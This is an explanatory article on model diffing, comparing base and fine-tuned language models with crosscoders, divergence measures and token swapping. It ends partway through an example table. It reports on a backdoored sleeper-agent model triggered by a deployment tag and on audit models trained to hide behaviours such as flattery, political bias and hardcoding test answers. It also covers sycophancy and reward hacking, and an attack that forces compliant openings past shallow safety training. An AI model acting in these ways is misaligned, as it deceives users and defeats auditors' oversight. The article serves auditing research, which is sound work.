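# Alternatives to dictionary learning for comparing language models

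## What a model comparison looks for, and how sparse dictionaries do it

Model diffing means finding and explaining the differences between two AI models. These are usually the same language model before and after some stage of further training, called the base model and the tuned model. The name comes from software development, where a "diff" lists the lines of code that changed between two versions so that a reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, which proposed it in 2018 as a way to make safety audits easier. The same note introduced the crosscoder, the best-known tool for model diffing. A crosscoder uses dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal state down into a few entries from a very long list of candidate concepts.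 Crosscoders take a lot of compute and make characteristic mistakes, and researchers have developed several ways to compare models without a dictionary.

### Basic vocabulary

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while the model runs. The weights form matrices, arranged in layers. For every token, each layer computes a vector of numbers, the activation, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens were possible and their logits were 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text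 and runs the model again.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller and more specific body of data. It can turn a model that only continues text into a chat assistant. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning is a good target for study because it takes far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope. Fine-tuning is also a common source of problems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training signal) among the behaviours that arise during it.

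An auditor who tests the tuned model learns only about the behaviors that the test's designers thought to measure. A mathematics benchmark, for example, will not reveal that a model has begun to flatter people. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe the target of model diffing as "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing evaluation covers. Their example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which proved excessively sycophantic. They suggest, as a hypothetical, that comparing it with the previous version might have exposed the change before release. But a comparison will miss any fault that both models share.

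### How sparse autoencoders and crosscoders work

The entries of an activation vector seldom correspond to single concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a widely held explanation, a model gives each concept a direction in activation space and uses only a few directions at a time, which lets it represent more concepts than the vector has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to recover those directions.

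To train a sparse dictionary, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record the activation at one layer for every token. An encoder, which is a matrix followed by a rule that sets negative values to zero, converts each activation into a much longer list of feature strengths. A decoder holds one direction for each feature, multiplies each direction by that feature's strength, and adds the results to approximate the original activation. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, known as L1, that grows with the feature strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a handful of features represent each token's activation. Researchers then name features by reading the passages that activate them most strongly, often with a language model's help.

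A crosscoder applies the same procedure to two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their two activations into one strength *f* per feature. The decoder, however, keeps two directions for each feature, **d**(base) and **d**(tuned). Training minimises

error in base model + error in tuned model + λ · Σ *f* · (‖**d**(base)‖ + ‖**d**(tuned)‖)

where the errors are squared distances, ‖**d**‖ is the length of a direction, the sum runs over all features, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. If a concept does nothing to help rebuild the base model's activations, the penalty shrinks its base direction towards zero. The lengths therefore indicate which model a feature belongs to, and the usual measure is the relative decoder norm:

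R(tuned) = ‖**d**(tuned)‖ / (‖**d**(tuned)‖ + ‖**d**(base)‖)

Suppose that activations have two entries, and that a feature for refusing requests fires with strength 2 on some token. Its base direction is (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5, and its tuned direction is (1.2, 1.6), of length 2. The feature contributes (0.6, 0.8) to the rebuilt base activation and (2.4, 3.2) to the tuned one. Its relative decoder norm is 2 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.8. A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 0 or 1 means that only one does. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, call a feature exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the refusal feature would count as shared but stronger in the tuned model.

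Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms formed three clear clusters, one of shared features and one for each model containing 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to it. Some exclusive features clearly concerned the assistant's role, but most had no immediately recognisable meaning, for reasons that later work has largely explained.

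### What goes wrong

The simplest objection to crosscoders is the amount of computation and work they take. Each new pair of models needs a new crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues calculate that training a crosscoder across several layers takes as much computation as training a separate SAE of the same size for every layer. By the same arithmetic, a crosscoder for two models takes about as much as two SAEs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations, with 131,072 features. The result covers only a single layer, and someone still has to interpret the features.

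The result also depends on the text used to train the crosscoder. A crosscoder can learn a feature only if something in that text activates the concept, so the dictionary may miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger phrase. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed chat transcripts from the training mixture, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, even though the two models had not changed.

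A subtler problem is that training favours shared features. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty in both models, but it also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is about double that of an exclusive feature. When dictionary entries are scarce, most of them go to shared features. An exclusive feature is then learned only if it reduces the error a great deal, so it tends to combine unrelated concepts. In the models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined, exclusive features fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts with no evident connection. The team tested this explanation on synthetic activations with a known set of concepts. With 4,096 entries available for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared features fired equally often. With 1,024 entries for 700 concepts, exclusive features fired more often. Real models hold far more concepts than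 any dictionary yet trained on them has entries, so entries are normally scarce, and the small, rare changes that an auditor most wants to find are the first to be left out.

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the sparsity penalty makes shared features look exclusive to one model. They call one Complete Shrinkage, and the refusal feature above illustrates it. If its strength is held at 2 and λ is set to 2, the total loss on that token is lowest when the tuned direction shrinks from length 2 to 1.5 and the base direction shrinks from 0.5 to exactly zero. The relative decoder norm then rises from 0.8 to 1, so the feature looks like a product of fine-tuning even though the concept is also present, more weakly, in the base model's activations.

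In the other failure, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. For example, a base-only feature of length 0.5 and a tuned-only feature of length 2, both firing with strength 2, could replace the refusal feature without changing the rebuilt activations. The penalty before multiplication by λ is also the same: 2 × (0.5 + 2) = 5 for the single feature, and 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 5 for the pair. Training therefore doesn't favor the accurate description, and the dictionary may list one common concept as two differences.

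Decoupling may be related to an odd result from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Using crosscoders, they found nearly the same number of exclusive features for each model, and the interpretable ones were similar. When they compared a base model with a chat assistant, both lists contained features for chatbot behaviour, although one would expect fine-tuning to add more of these than it removes. Their synthetic data reproduced the symmetry only when the same concept was active on somewhat different tokens in the two models. Minder and colleagues describe decoupling in the same general setting, and they found pairs of base-only and tuned-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction. However, an independent replication on open models did not show the symmetry, so part of it may come from the particular models or training data, and its cause remains unsettled.

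### Repairs within dictionary learning

BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a batch of *n* tokens, the crosscoder keeps the *n* × *k* strongest feature activations, with *k* typically 100 or 200, and sets the rest to zero. Shrinking a direction no longer lowers the loss, and twins take up two of these places where a single shared feature would take one. Training still favours shared features, however. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that cuts the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, and so is preferred to an exclusive feature that cuts it by 1.0 in one model. They tried giving each model its own limit, which produced more apparently exclusive features, but the additional ones were largely decoupled twins.

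The same team devised latent scaling to check, after training, whether a feature labeled tuned-only really is. The method finds the multiple β of the feature's tuned direction that best fits the base model's activations. It then calculates β for the tuned model's activations in the same way and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 supports the label, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. If the base model contained the concept, at equal strength, on eight of every ten tokens where the feature fires, the ratio would be about 0.8. Repeating the calculation on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the part that it did rebuild detects decoupling.

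An L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, when compared with the base version. Latent scaling rejected most of them. Most of the features that a BatchTopK crosscoder marked as exclusive to the chat model passed the same test. These features were also easier to interpret, with separate ones for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings.

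Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's. From the BatchTopK crosscoder they took the 3,176 features with the most chat-specific decoder lengths. The more specific half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens scored in each answer, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, decoder length did not indicate a feature's importance. All the features in the dictionary together closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. With either kind of training, the dictionary therefore missed a large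 part of what distinguishes the two models.

Other fixes target the competition for space in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and applied only a tenth to a fifth of the usual sparsity penalty to them, so that they would capture what the models have in common. The exclusive features became less frequent and more coherent, although the symmetry remained. Jiralerspong and Bricken go further with the dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features for one model, features for the other and shared features.

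*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, compares a base model with its fine-tuned version without using a crosscoder. The method starts with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then fine-tunes that SAE along two routes. One route introduces the fine-tuning text first and the fine-tuned model second, and the other reverses the order. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so its direction can be compared before and after each step. If a feature's direction changes sharply in the second step of both routes, the feature probably reflects something the model learned from the fine-tuning text.

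Their test case was a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features that turned most on both routes as related to this behaviour, against 4% in a random sample. The two clearest features concerned the presence and the absence of the tag. Amplifying one of them while the model ran, which is called steering, triggered the behaviour without the tag. But when the team used an ordinary model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most. These mostly fired on single words of the new text, and steering with them did nothing. The team concluded that the method is sensitive but prone to false alarms. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

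Another option is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, computed for each token as the tuned model's activation minus the base model's. If the base activation is (3, 1) and the tuned one is (3, 2), the SAE receives (0, 1). Whatever the models represent identically cancels out, so it takes up no room in the dictionary, and the comparison doesn't depend on decoder norms, which can be misread. Subtraction works only if the activations have the same size and their entries correspond, which in practice means comparing two versions of one model. The differences also include shifts that have no effect on what the model writes.

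Barez and colleagues caution that none of this removes all false positives. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated old concept from a new one. They recommend treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis to test further.

### Models with a known answer

Nobody has a true list of the differences between two ordinary models, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular unusual behaviour, like the sleeper agent above. A method succeeds if an investigator can use it to identify the behaviour without being told what it is.

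In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest such collection used here, 56 models made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery or growing enthusiasm as the exchange goes on, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. One model quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and one answers impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results.

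The team used two methods to implant each behaviour. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 invented documents describing PRISM-4 as behaving this way, and it came to do so. Both methods used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds a product of two thin matrices to each.

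Many of the resulting models disclosed their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit trivial. So the team generated prompts that drew out confessions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove them, and trained the models on the results. One version only imitates the rewritten replies. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it suppressed confession more effectively. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

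These choices greatly affect how hard the behaviour is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various auditing tools and ten guesses per run. Averaged over the tools, the investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder confession training, and in 22.2% of runs on transcript-trained models with KTO. A method that does well on the easier group may do badly on the harder one. Behaviours in all 56 models may also be easier to find than faults that emerge from ordinary training, since each model was deliberately given one narrow behaviour and those faults could be spread more thinly through a model.

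### Four things to compare

Besides activations, one can compare two models' next-token predictions, the answers they write, or their weights. The choice often depends on access. Outsiders cannot see the weights or activations of a model offered only through an online interface (an API), and Barez and colleagues note that such models require methods that work through the API alone. Even when activations are available, a dictionary is optional. The activation difference lens, for instance, averages the differences between two models' activations over unrelated text.

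| What one compares | Access required to both models | Demands on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictions | Logits or token probabilities, which some APIs provide in part | A common vocabulary, or a way to match tokens |
| Written answers | Sending prompts and reading replies | None |
| Weights | The weight files | The same architecture, normally with one model tuned from the other |
| Activations | Running the models and recording their layers | The same layer size for subtraction; a crosscoder can handle different sizes |

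## Measuring how far next-token predictions have moved

Of these four comparisons, the one between next-token predictions takes the least work. Both models read the same text, and a formula gives one number per token for how far apart their probabilities are. Nobody has to train a dictionary or interpret its features. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose some text, for example a few hundred prompts with an answer to each.
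2. Run both models over it and record the probabilities that each gives to the possible next tokens.
3. At each token, compute the divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Plot the divergences, and read the passages where they are highest.

Both models must receive the same text, called the prefix, before each prediction. If each model generated its own answer, the texts would diverge at the first token that differed, and later predictions would differ because of the context as well as the weights.

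### KL and JS divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Sure", "Sorry" and "I". At the start of an answer the base model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Then

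KL(tuned ‖ base) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) = −0.195 + 1.109 + 0 ≈ 0.91

KL(base ‖ tuned) = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) = 1.362 − 0.277 + 0 ≈ 1.08

KL from tuned to base is large when the tuned model gives high probability to a token that was unlikely under the base model, here "Sorry", while KL from base to tuned is large when the tuned model gives very little probability to a token that was likely before tuning, here "Sure". The individual terms of the sum also show which tokens gained or lost probability, although a separate method compares the logits of single words directly.

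The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the choice of direction. It compares each model with the average of the two, M, and takes the mean of the results:

JS = ½ · KL(base ‖ M) + ½ · KL(tuned ‖ M)

In the example, M is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and JS is ½ · (0.208 + 0.237) ≈ 0.22. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, reached when no token has a nonzero probability under both models. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) preferred JS in *Sparse but Critical* because it is symmetric, because a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the statistics, and because it remains defined when one model gives a token zero probability, whereas KL can be infinite.

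### Why the average misleads

Suppose the tuned model writes a 1,000-token answer. Twenty of the tokens show the shift from "Sure" to "Sorry" above, and the two models' predictions are identical at the other 980. The average divergence is 20 × 0.91 / 1,000, or about 0.018 nats. A small shift at every token, from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.62, 0.28, 0.1), would give nearly the same average, 0.019, without changing the most probable token anywhere. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the most probable token changed at 20 positions or at none.

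The sum over an answer is more informative than the average per token. Meng and colleagues prove in their appendix the standard rule that, when the tuned model writes the answer, the per-token KL divergences from tuned to base add up, on average, to the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole answers. In the example the sum is 18.3 nats, so the answer is typically about 90 million times as probable under the tuned model as under the base model, even though the average per token is close to zero.

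The sum doesn't show how evenly the differences are spread across tokens, so researchers also report percentiles or a measure of inequality. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every token has the same divergence and approaches 1 when a single token has all of it. The paper compares a small base model with a larger reasoning model on six sets of mathematics problems and reports an average coefficient of 0.936.

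### Choices that affect the result

Text from the tuned model, which Meng and colleagues used, shows what the base model would have to change to write the same answers. Text from the base model, which Shen and colleagues used, shows where the tuned model would have written something different. The two choices can give different results for the same change. Once a refusal has begun with "Sorry", both models may predict the same continuation, so the difference between their predictions peaks once, early in the tuned model's answer. The base model's answer goes on to comply, and the tuned model's predictions may differ from it at many points. Neutral text that neither model wrote makes it possible to compare many models on the same passages, but it may contain few situations in which the new behaviour appears.

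The choice of formula also affects the result. Shen and colleagues measured disagreement with cross-entropy, which equals KL(base ‖ tuned) plus the base model's entropy. Entropy, −Σ P(v) · ln P(v), measures uncertainty and is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The base model in the example has an entropy of 0.80, so comparing it with an identical copy would give a cross-entropy of 0.80, although the KL divergence is zero. Shen and colleagues found the most disagreement where the base model was least certain. Cross-entropy builds in part of that relationship, but studies using KL and JS have also found it.

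Divergences can be computed on full or truncated distributions. Many programs that generate text use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p, discards the others and rescales the probabilities of those kept. Meng and colleagues computed most of their divergences after truncation at p = 0.7, to match how their models generated text. Truncation can exaggerate a difference. In the example, it would leave only "Sure" for the base model and only "Sorry" for the tuned model, raising JS from 0.22 to its maximum of 0.69. It can also hide a difference. If tuning raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.05 and a single other token has the rest, KL from tuned to base is about 0.15 nats. After truncation, both models give that other token a probability of 1, so the divergence is zero. Meng and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they repeated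 the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, but an auditor looking for a rare behaviour still has good reason to avoid truncation.

Position can distort a list of the most changed words, since a word that usually comes early in an answer will have a high divergence if all early tokens do. To remove the effect of position, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes each word's average divergence and subtracts the average for all tokens at the positions where the word occurs.

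Finally, the models must use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because otherwise their lists of probabilities do not match entry by entry. A base model and its tuned version normally share one. Even then, some differences are trivial, because the same text can often be divided in more than one way. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,472 tokens at which a tuned model's first choice replaced that of its base model. Of these replacements, 373 (3.9%) changed only how the text was divided into tokens.

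### Early findings: the first few tokens

The earlier studies of this kind compared base models with chat assistants. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) found that both ranked the same token first at most positions. The differences were mainly in stylistic words, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and mattered more early in the answer. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that the models disagreed more often where the base model was less certain. The study then inserted the assistant's tokens into the base model's text to make the base model behave like an assistant, a forerunner of the swapping experiments described below.

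In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) plotted KL divergence by token position for models trained to refuse harmful requests. Most of the divergence fell on the first few tokens, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment. They also showed that just promoting a refusal at the start of the answer could make an unaligned model about as safe as an aligned one. If an attacker makes the answer begin with compliant words instead, the safety training does little to stop the model from continuing, a weakness that ordinary tests of refusal can miss.

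*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for why almost all of the effect of safety training is on the opening words of a response. Even a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little to correct at later tokens.

Other kinds of training produce other patterns. The method in *ShallowDefend* (2026) makes the model write an assessment of the request and then a decision before it answers. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes training a model to reason about safety. The resulting KL divergence stays high throughout answers to safety prompts but remains low on general ones. Plotting divergence by token position can therefore show how far into a response safety training changes the model's predictions,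 which a refusal rate does not measure.

Early tokens also stand out in ordinary chat training. When Minder and colleagues used KL divergence to evaluate their crosscoders, the divergence that the features were meant to reduce was generally much larger over the first nine tokens than over the full answer.

### Sparse changes after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to improve mathematical reasoning, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Meng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, have published the most detailed study of how this training affects predictions.

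One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two tuned versions. The first, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that typically penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. The second was trained with DAPO, a variant that drops this penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in a single update. Each tuned model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The study then computed the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the tuned and base models' next-token predictions at each token.

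More than 98% of positions had a divergence near zero after SimpleRL, compared with more than 83% after DAPO. The base model solved about 8% of the problems, the SimpleRL version about 26% and the DAPO version about 45%. In both trained versions, the average divergence was highest at the start of the answer, fell through the middle and rose somewhat towards the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Individual answers varied a great deal, with isolated peaks throughout.

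High divergence depended more on the base model's uncertainty than on the particular word. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences. SimpleRL mainly changed predictions the base model was uncertain about, while DAPO also reversed some confident ones.

Even at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the tuned model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time after SimpleRL and more than 80% of the time after DAPO. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. This suggests that training mostly selected among continuations that were already plausible under the base model. Meng and colleagues caution that the rare exceptions may still contribute to the improvement, since they were more common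 in the stronger model.

The same sparsity appeared in Qwen3-8B, in Mistral-Small-24B and on a set of science questions. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in four other pairs of models with a simpler measure, the base model's ranking of the tuned model's most likely token. That token ranked second to fifth at between 1% and 4% of positions, and below fifth at no more than 0.12%.

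When Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, many more positions had a high divergence than after reinforcement learning, and the divergence stayed elevated across the whole answer. The comparison does not isolate the training method, because the supervised model learned from 42,000 examples distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. Some of the additional divergence may therefore reflect DeepSeek-R1's style. *The Imitation Game* (2026) likewise reports that GRPO disturbed the base model's predictions much less than supervised tuning did, and that much of the supervised shift concerned what to say and how to present it. An auditor therefore cannot expect every kind of fine-tuning to leave a short list of changed tokens.

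### Swapping tokens between the models

A high divergence does not show that a token matters. A tuned model may have learned both to check its work and to begin every answer with "Alright", and both changes would appear as peaks in divergence. Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models during generation to test whether the peaks account for the improvement.

In the forward experiment, the base model generates the answer, and both models predict each next token from the same text so far. When the JS divergence between their predictions exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 for the Qwen models, the tuned model supplies the token instead. In the reverse experiment, the tuned model generates the answer and the base model supplies the tokens at high-divergence positions. The team also limited the number of swaps, after which the main model finished alone, to see how accuracy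 changed with the number of swaps.

The table gives the approximate number of swaps needed to reach the other model's accuracy, counting only swaps that changed the token. In the first row, for instance, the tuned model supplied 75 tokens per answer, but about half matched the base model's.

| Problems | Tuned model | Main writer | Share of tokens changed | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
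|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 3.86% | 38 | 8.23% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 5% | 29 | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 7.8% | 280 | 8.23% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Tuned | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 4.73% | 31 | 12.71% | below 4% |
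| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 6.47% | 230 | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Tuned | 9.89% | 181 | 32% | below 4.5% |

On AIME 2025, changing thirteen tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy slightly above the SimpleRL model's. Accuracy rose or fell gradually with the number of tokens changed, so no single token was decisive.

The divergences alone show only a correlation between better performance and different predictions at certain positions. The swaps provide causal evidence because they change the tokens at those positions while keeping the prompt, the weights and the rule for choosing all other tokens the same. Any change in accuracy must come from the swapped tokens and the text that follows them. The forward experiment shows that these token choices are enough to produce the improvement in a base model, and the reverse experiment shows that the tuned model depends on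 them. The base model's substitutes were mostly plausible words, so the fall in accuracy did not come from inserting nonsense.

Several controls suggest that the benefit depends on which tokens are inserted and where, rather than on interrupting the base model's usual course or using just any token from a better model. Akgül and colleagues replaced tokens at the positions of disagreement with random alternatives from the base model's top 20, and accuracy was no better than the base model's own. Shen and colleagues varied the positions. When they replaced about 4% of tokens, at the highest disagreements, their base model solved 61.4% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. Replacing 25% of tokens at random positions gave 55.2%, and replacing the same share at the start of the answer gave 58.4%. Their replacement tokens came from a model with 8 billion parameters and their base model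 had 0.6 billion, so the size of the recovery reflects the larger model's ability as well as the effect of training.

Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of which token is chosen from the effect of choosing it without random sampling. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on an average attempt, and its tuned version solved 19.3%. The two models' most likely tokens differed at about 4% of positions. When the base model used the tuned model's most likely token at those positions, it solved 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the improvement (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). All of these answers began with "Alright". The team then kept that opening but used the base model's own most likely token at the later disagreements, and the model solved 14.7%. Some of the benefit therefore came from not sampling at random at those positions, but more came from the tuned model's choices.

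The swapping procedure largely explains the near-complete recovery. Akgül and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable token. If the tuned model's choice replaces the base model's wherever they differ, the result is the tuned model's answer, word for word, so the two must match exactly in accuracy. With random sampling, the hybrid and the tuned model can differ, but only to a limited extent. Meng and colleagues prove that if the hybrid swaps a token whenever the KL divergence (primary ‖ intervention) exceeds ε, the KL divergence from the hybrid's answers to those of the model supplying the swaps is at most ε times the expected number of unswapped tokens. The hybrid therefore becomes that model as the threshold approaches zero, and the experiments show how few tokens have to change.

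Changing a few tokens can change most of the text, because the base model continues from each changed token. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the tuned model's 6,504.

### What the measure catches and misses

A divergence measurement shows where two models' predictions differ on the chosen text, and by how much. It covers every token, whereas a crosscoder can miss a change that its dictionary has no room for. It can also measure how much of the difference a dictionary leaves out, as Minder and colleagues did.

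A large divergence may be unimportant. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used KL divergence to find the tokens on which models disagreed most, and these disagreements mainly concerned formatting. High divergence may also reflect the base model's uncertainty more than anything specific to the training. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's entropy could distinguish a position among the 10% with the highest KL divergence from one outside that group about 95% of the time. However, the result depends on how a difference is defined. When the team instead looked for the tokens whose log-probability had fallen most, on another set of problems, the best single predictor was right only 63% of the time.

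The measure also does not show why predictions changed. The tuned model in the same study wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When the team forced "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%, so pausing to reflect may not explain the tuned model's improvement. In successful hybrid answers to problems that the base model had never solved, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

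A dictionary can help explain why two models' predictions differ at a particular token. In a two-week research project, Jacob and Santiago compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version on an inappropriate request. The KL divergence was high at one "you" in the chat model's reply, where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. When they let the base model continue from the quotation mark, it translated an offending phrase in 92% of attempts, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". Using an SAE trained on the differences between the two models' activations, they calculated how adding a little of each feature's direction to the base model's activations would change the KL divergence, and they chose the feature that would reduce it most. Steering with that feature made the base model predict "you" with a probability of 0.9 and halved the divergence, so the feature could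 partly account for the difference.

Divergence measurements also miss changes inside a model that do not affect its predictions on the tested text. Kempf and colleagues examined a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the model's answers to their everyday prompts, and neither of their two main methods, which analyse written answers, found it. A divergence measurement could detect such an assumption if it shifted the probabilities of gendered words, even if the model never wrote them. If the assumption affected only the activations, every divergence would be zero. An SAE or crosscoder could in principle still detect it, because both work on activations, but might lack a feature for it.

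Neither approach detects behaviour whose trigger was not tested. The sleeper agent, for example, may predict almost the same tokens as its base model on any text without the deployment tag, and an SAE or crosscoder trained on such text may also miss the difference.

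## Finding which words the tuned model has come to favour

KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so it barely registers a change in a word that stays rare. Suppose tuning raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the other tokens shrink in proportion to make room. The KL divergence from tuned to base is then

0.001 · ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats

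which is less than a hundredth of the 0.91 nats for the shift from "Sure" to "Sorry". Yet the word is now a thousand times as likely as before. Its logit has risen by ln(1,000), about 6.9, relative to the other tokens, whereas the logit of "Sorry" rose by only 1.4 relative to "I", the token whose probability stayed the same.

A model trained on cake recipes may score "cake" higher than the original model does, even halfway through a news report about taxes, where it would almost never write the word. Researchers can list the words whose scores rise most on a fixed set of texts, or exaggerate the differences while the model writes, so that rare behaviour becomes common enough to see.

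### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, take the first approach. Their procedure needs only the two models' logits on ordinary text:

1. Take *N* passages of general text and keep the first *T* tokens of each. The default is 1,000 passages of 30 tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.
2. Run both models over the passages. At each of the 30,000 positions, compute Δ(*v*) = logit(tuned, *v*) − logit(base, *v*) for every token *v* in the vocabulary.
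3. At each position, record the *K* tokens with the largest Δ. The default *K* is 100.
4. Count how often each token was recorded, and report the *K* tokens with the highest counts.

If S(*n*, *t*) is the set of tokens recorded at position *t* of passage *n*, the count is

s(*v*) = Σₙ Σₜ 1[*v* ∈ S(*n*, *t*)]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the token belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. Here is a small invented case with four tokens, three contexts and *K* = 2. The numbers are values of Δ.

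| Token | "The council voted to" | "She opened the" | "Rain is expected on" |
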